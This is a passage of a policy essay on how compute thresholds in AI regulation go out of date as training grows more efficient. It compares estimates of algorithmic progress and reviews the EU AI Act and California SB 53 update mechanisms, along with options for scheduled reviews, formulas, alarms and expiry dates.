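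The regulator can close the gap by setting the threshold at the level it will need to reach by the end of the review period. For yearly reviews and an eight-month halving time, that means starting at 3.5 × 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶. A lower starting threshold means more testing at the beginning. If each halving of the threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ multiplies the number of models by the same factor, Kumar and Manning's counts for those two thresholds imply that 3.5 × 10²⁵ would have caught about seven models in April 2025. On the same assumption, a threshold of 1.25 × 10²⁵, low enough to last two years, would have caught about 23.

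The period also has to include the time it takes to change the rule. Mark and Scher estimate that ordinary US rulemaking takes up to eight months. With a review every 12 months, the evidence behind a threshold could be 20 months old when a new threshold replaces it. To last that long, the threshold would have to start at 1.8 × 10²⁵ with the longer halving time, or 3.1 × 10²⁴ with the shorter one.

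Chips are getting cheaper, and reaching a given capability takes less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that these trends together reduce the hardware needed for a given capability, so inspectors have to monitor more computing power over time or monitor broadly from the start. If computing per dollar doubles every two years and the compute needed halves every eight months, the price of a given capability halves every six months. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years, which many more companies could afford.

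At best, the formula keeps a screen as good as it was on the first day. Nobody knows whether 10²⁶ was the right threshold to begin with, and Wren, the small hacking model, was already dangerous at 6 × 10²⁴.

### How fast training is getting more efficient

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, is that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, or fell about threefold a year. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from about a decade. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter post by Epoch AI, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for that estimate, recalculated with newer data. Ho and others also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result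 in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because the first is the 2024 result and the second is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Later work mostly suggests faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

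They then looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta had used the same methods and data at several sizes, so comparing the sizes showed how much capability extra compute adds. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the estimates for the three generations were about fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

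Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so a screen that ignores the teacher model's compute would become outdated faster than their figure suggests. Epoch AI cites an early example in which distillation kept 97% of a language model's abilities using 3% of its training compute.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a simpler method. For a given level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because a single low-compute model is enough to get past a screen. The estimated compute needed falls sixtyfold each year, halving every two months, but the estimate depends on the weight the analyst chose to give each capability level.

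Such lines also tend to rest on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through those two models would imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls more than 200 millionfold a year.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that better methods help small and large training runs about equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training small models with and without various innovations. Most of the innovations helped a little, and by about the same factor at every size. Together, the tested innovations made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

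The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew from 7.9 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. In an extrapolation to the compute budgets of 2023, switching to the Transformer and better balancing model size with training data accounted for 88% of the progress since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale. Total progress over that period was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, it might be only about twentyfold.

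Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could have misled earlier researchers. If one innovation helps more as training runs grow, and companies keep building bigger models, its efficiency gain over the old method rises every year. This looks like a steady stream of discoveries, though researchers may have made only one.

If that is right, a regulator shouldn't apply a decay rate measured at the frontier to a much lower threshold, because a threshold of 10²² might last considerably longer than one of 10²⁶. The past rate would also be a poor guide to the future, because the threshold would decay in jumps as big innovations arrived, and the next one could come next month or in five years.

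But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments used fewer than 10¹⁸ operations each, and Epoch AI calls extending their results to about 10²³ a heroic extrapolation. A screen at 10²⁶ is a thousand times higher still. Gundlach and colleagues also left out innovations after 2023, including reasoning models, and did no experiments on better training data. Data probably matters a great deal, because models improved in the year before Epoch AI's post without much growth in training compute.

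| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | What 10²⁶ becomes after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 11 months | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and others (2024) | Statistical model of past language models | About 3 times | 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks combined into one scale | 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
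| Epoch AI | Personal best guess after reviewing the evidence | 10 times | 3.6 months | 10²⁵ |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60 times | 2 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

The Epoch AI post gives an 80% chance that the true rate is a factor of 2 to 50 a year, which corresponds to halving times from 12 months down to about two. No single review schedule suits that whole range. A regulator should probably plan on a halving time of about four months, because testing some harmless models after overestimating the rate is better than missing dangerous ones after underestimating it. It should treat that figure as provisional for hacking or biology, since these estimates measure general performance and the resources needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall at a different rate.

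### How quickly the frontier moves

Efficiency determines how soon smaller developers can reach a given ability. The regulator also needs to know how fast the strongest models are improving, because that determines how soon they will outgrow its tests.

Epoch AI tracks model capabilities with its Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method to updated data. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason at length. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 ten months later. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found a similar acceleration, from about eight points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

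At the rate of progress in the 2025 paper, the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four or five months. UK AISI took about that long to build the Zero Energy network. Testers who start building a new network today should therefore make its task at least twice as long as those current models can complete, or it may be too easy by the time they finish it.

The index can also show how much time a release rule might give defenders. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, about the same as OpenAI's best models from February and March. If that gap is typical, holding back an American model gives defenders four or five months, although the margins of error on the scores could change this estimate by a few months.

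A general index can still miss a specialized model like Wren. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images.

### What the review clauses provide

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. By late July 2026, almost two years after the law entered into force, the threshold was still 10²⁵. If the training compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations when the law entered into force would have needed only about 1.25 × 10²⁴ by then.

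The Commission may have good reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged. It can already designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and lowering it would add to a workload that is already growing. That workload might lead the Commission to raise the threshold instead. A review clause that mentions only technical progress gives little guidance on how to weigh lowering the threshold against raising it.

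California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, but the reviewer can only recommend changes. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics, industry and the open-source community. It must also align the definitions with any adopted in federal law, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress enacted an outdated threshold, the department could end up recommending the same one.

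The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Legislature has to adopt any update. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but amendments replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53. It would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would let a commission adjust a threshold of 10²⁶ in the same way.

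Legislators proposed a lower threshold before the first recommendations were due. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1, a California bill from 7 December 2026 that would cut SB 53's compute threshold to 10²⁵. If it passes in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it will take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after SB 53 became law. If 10²⁶ was the right threshold in September 2025 and the halving time is eight months, 10²⁵ will be almost exactly right when the bill takes effect and too high after that. If the halving time is four months, 10²⁵ will already be about ten times too high when the bill takes effect.

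The bill shows that a legislature can revise a threshold without waiting for an agency. But a California threshold based on evidence from December would typically take effect 13 months later and stay in force for at least another year. Legislators who expect to follow this timetable should use the 24-month row of the earlier table.

### Scheduled reviews, formulas, alarms and expiry dates

Regular reviews are the most predictable option because developers know when the threshold might change. Proposed intervals vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues cite one treaty proposal under which governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and a paper by Heim and Koessler that suggests revising it as often as every couple of months. A two-month cycle would keep the gap small even with a four-month halving time, but it could work only if the regulator can change the threshold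 without eight months of rulemaking or a vote.

Frequent changes to the screen are less disruptive than frequent changes to the capability threshold. If the regulator lowers the screen while a company is two months into a training run, the company may have to submit a model it had not expected to submit. If the model is harmless, this delays its release by a few weeks. A change in the capability threshold could stop the release after the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies should get several months' notice of such a change except in an emergency.

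A legislature could instead write the decay formula into the law, such as a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ and halves every eight months. Any developer could calculate next year's threshold today, and no lobbyist could delay it. But nobody knows the right halving time. If the law assumes eight months and the right figure is four, the threshold will be eight times too high after two years. If it assumes four and the right figure is 11, the threshold will be about 14 times too low, and testers will have to examine far too many harmless models. The law therefore needs to set a floor and give someone the power to correct the formula.

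Events, such as a sudden change in the pace of progress, could also trigger a review. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a doubling of that pace in simulated data. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. If the pace had a 10% chance of doubling each quarter and the method caught every doubling, it would raise about ten true alarms and 34 false ones over 100 quarters.

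The method's false alarms are acceptable if an alarm only makes the regulator take a closer look, but they make it far too unreliable for changing a threshold automatically. The method can also miss real changes. In the historical data, it found a 1.95-fold speedup in progress around April 2024, just short of the doubling it was designed to flag.

More specific events make better triggers. If models pass a test every time, the testers need a new one. If a model below the screen exceeds the capability threshold, the screen is too high. The regulator could look for such models by testing ten a year, chosen at random from just below the screen. This would measure how quickly the screen becomes outdated for the capability that matters, without relying on estimates of general efficiency. A single dangerous model would be enough reason to lower the screen. Ten harmless ones would be weaker evidence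 for keeping it where it is, because up to 26% of the models in that range could still be dangerous (at 95% confidence).

The last option is an expiry date, which forces legislators to reconsider a threshold before it lapses. If the whole rule lapses with it, opponents only need to block a renewal vote, which is easy in a divided Congress. If a stricter threshold takes effect instead, the companies have a reason to help pass a new one. The law should specify that fallback threshold in advance.

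These methods work well together. A formula could lower the screen each quarter, and a yearly review could correct the halving time. An immediate review could follow whenever a model below the screen proves dangerous. The capability threshold could stay fixed between yearly reviews, because progress in training methods doesn't affect it.

### Who should be able to loosen a threshold

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in regulating fast-changing technology. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Letting an agency revise the thresholds quickly eases that dilemma, but it also gives companies and politicians a way to weaken the rules without a public vote.

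Pressure to loosen a threshold will be strongest just before an important model crosses it. A company whose nearly finished model succeeds in six attempts out of ten would benefit greatly if the threshold were raised to seven. It can argue that defences have improved or that a Chinese model is about to catch up, and it may be right. One protection is to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. The company could still argue for the change, but it would gain nothing for the model it was about to release.

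A regulator might raise the pass mark for two reasons. Hospitals may have become harder to attack, in which case a higher mark may add no harm, and independent experts can check the evidence. Or the government may want to accept more harm in return for faster releases, which is a political choice that the legislature should vote on. The regulator should have to state which reason applies, because otherwise an official could present a decision to accept more harm as a response to better defences.

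Tightening a threshold can be quicker. If testers discover that a model needs only two successes in ten to cause the harm they feared, the regulator should be able to lower the threshold at once. The change could expire after six months unless the legislature confirms it, which would protect developers from an official who uses an emergency to punish a company.

This makes the rules much easier to tighten than to loosen, so they could become stricter every year. If the screen kept falling, testers would eventually have to test student projects. They should therefore be able to raise or lower the screen within limits set by law, such as 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. Because a higher screen means less work for them, they should have to publish results from a sample of the models they plan to stop testing before they raise it. The imbalance is easier to defend for the capability threshold, because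 a model released under a threshold that was too loose may be impossible to recall.

If every member of a treaty has to agree to a change, loosening the thresholds is as hard as tightening them, so what happens when members don't agree matters more than the review itself. A fixed compute threshold would grow weaker each year that governments failed to agree on a new one. If the treaty instead lowered the threshold automatically, a member that wanted a looser rule would have to persuade the others to stop the decline.
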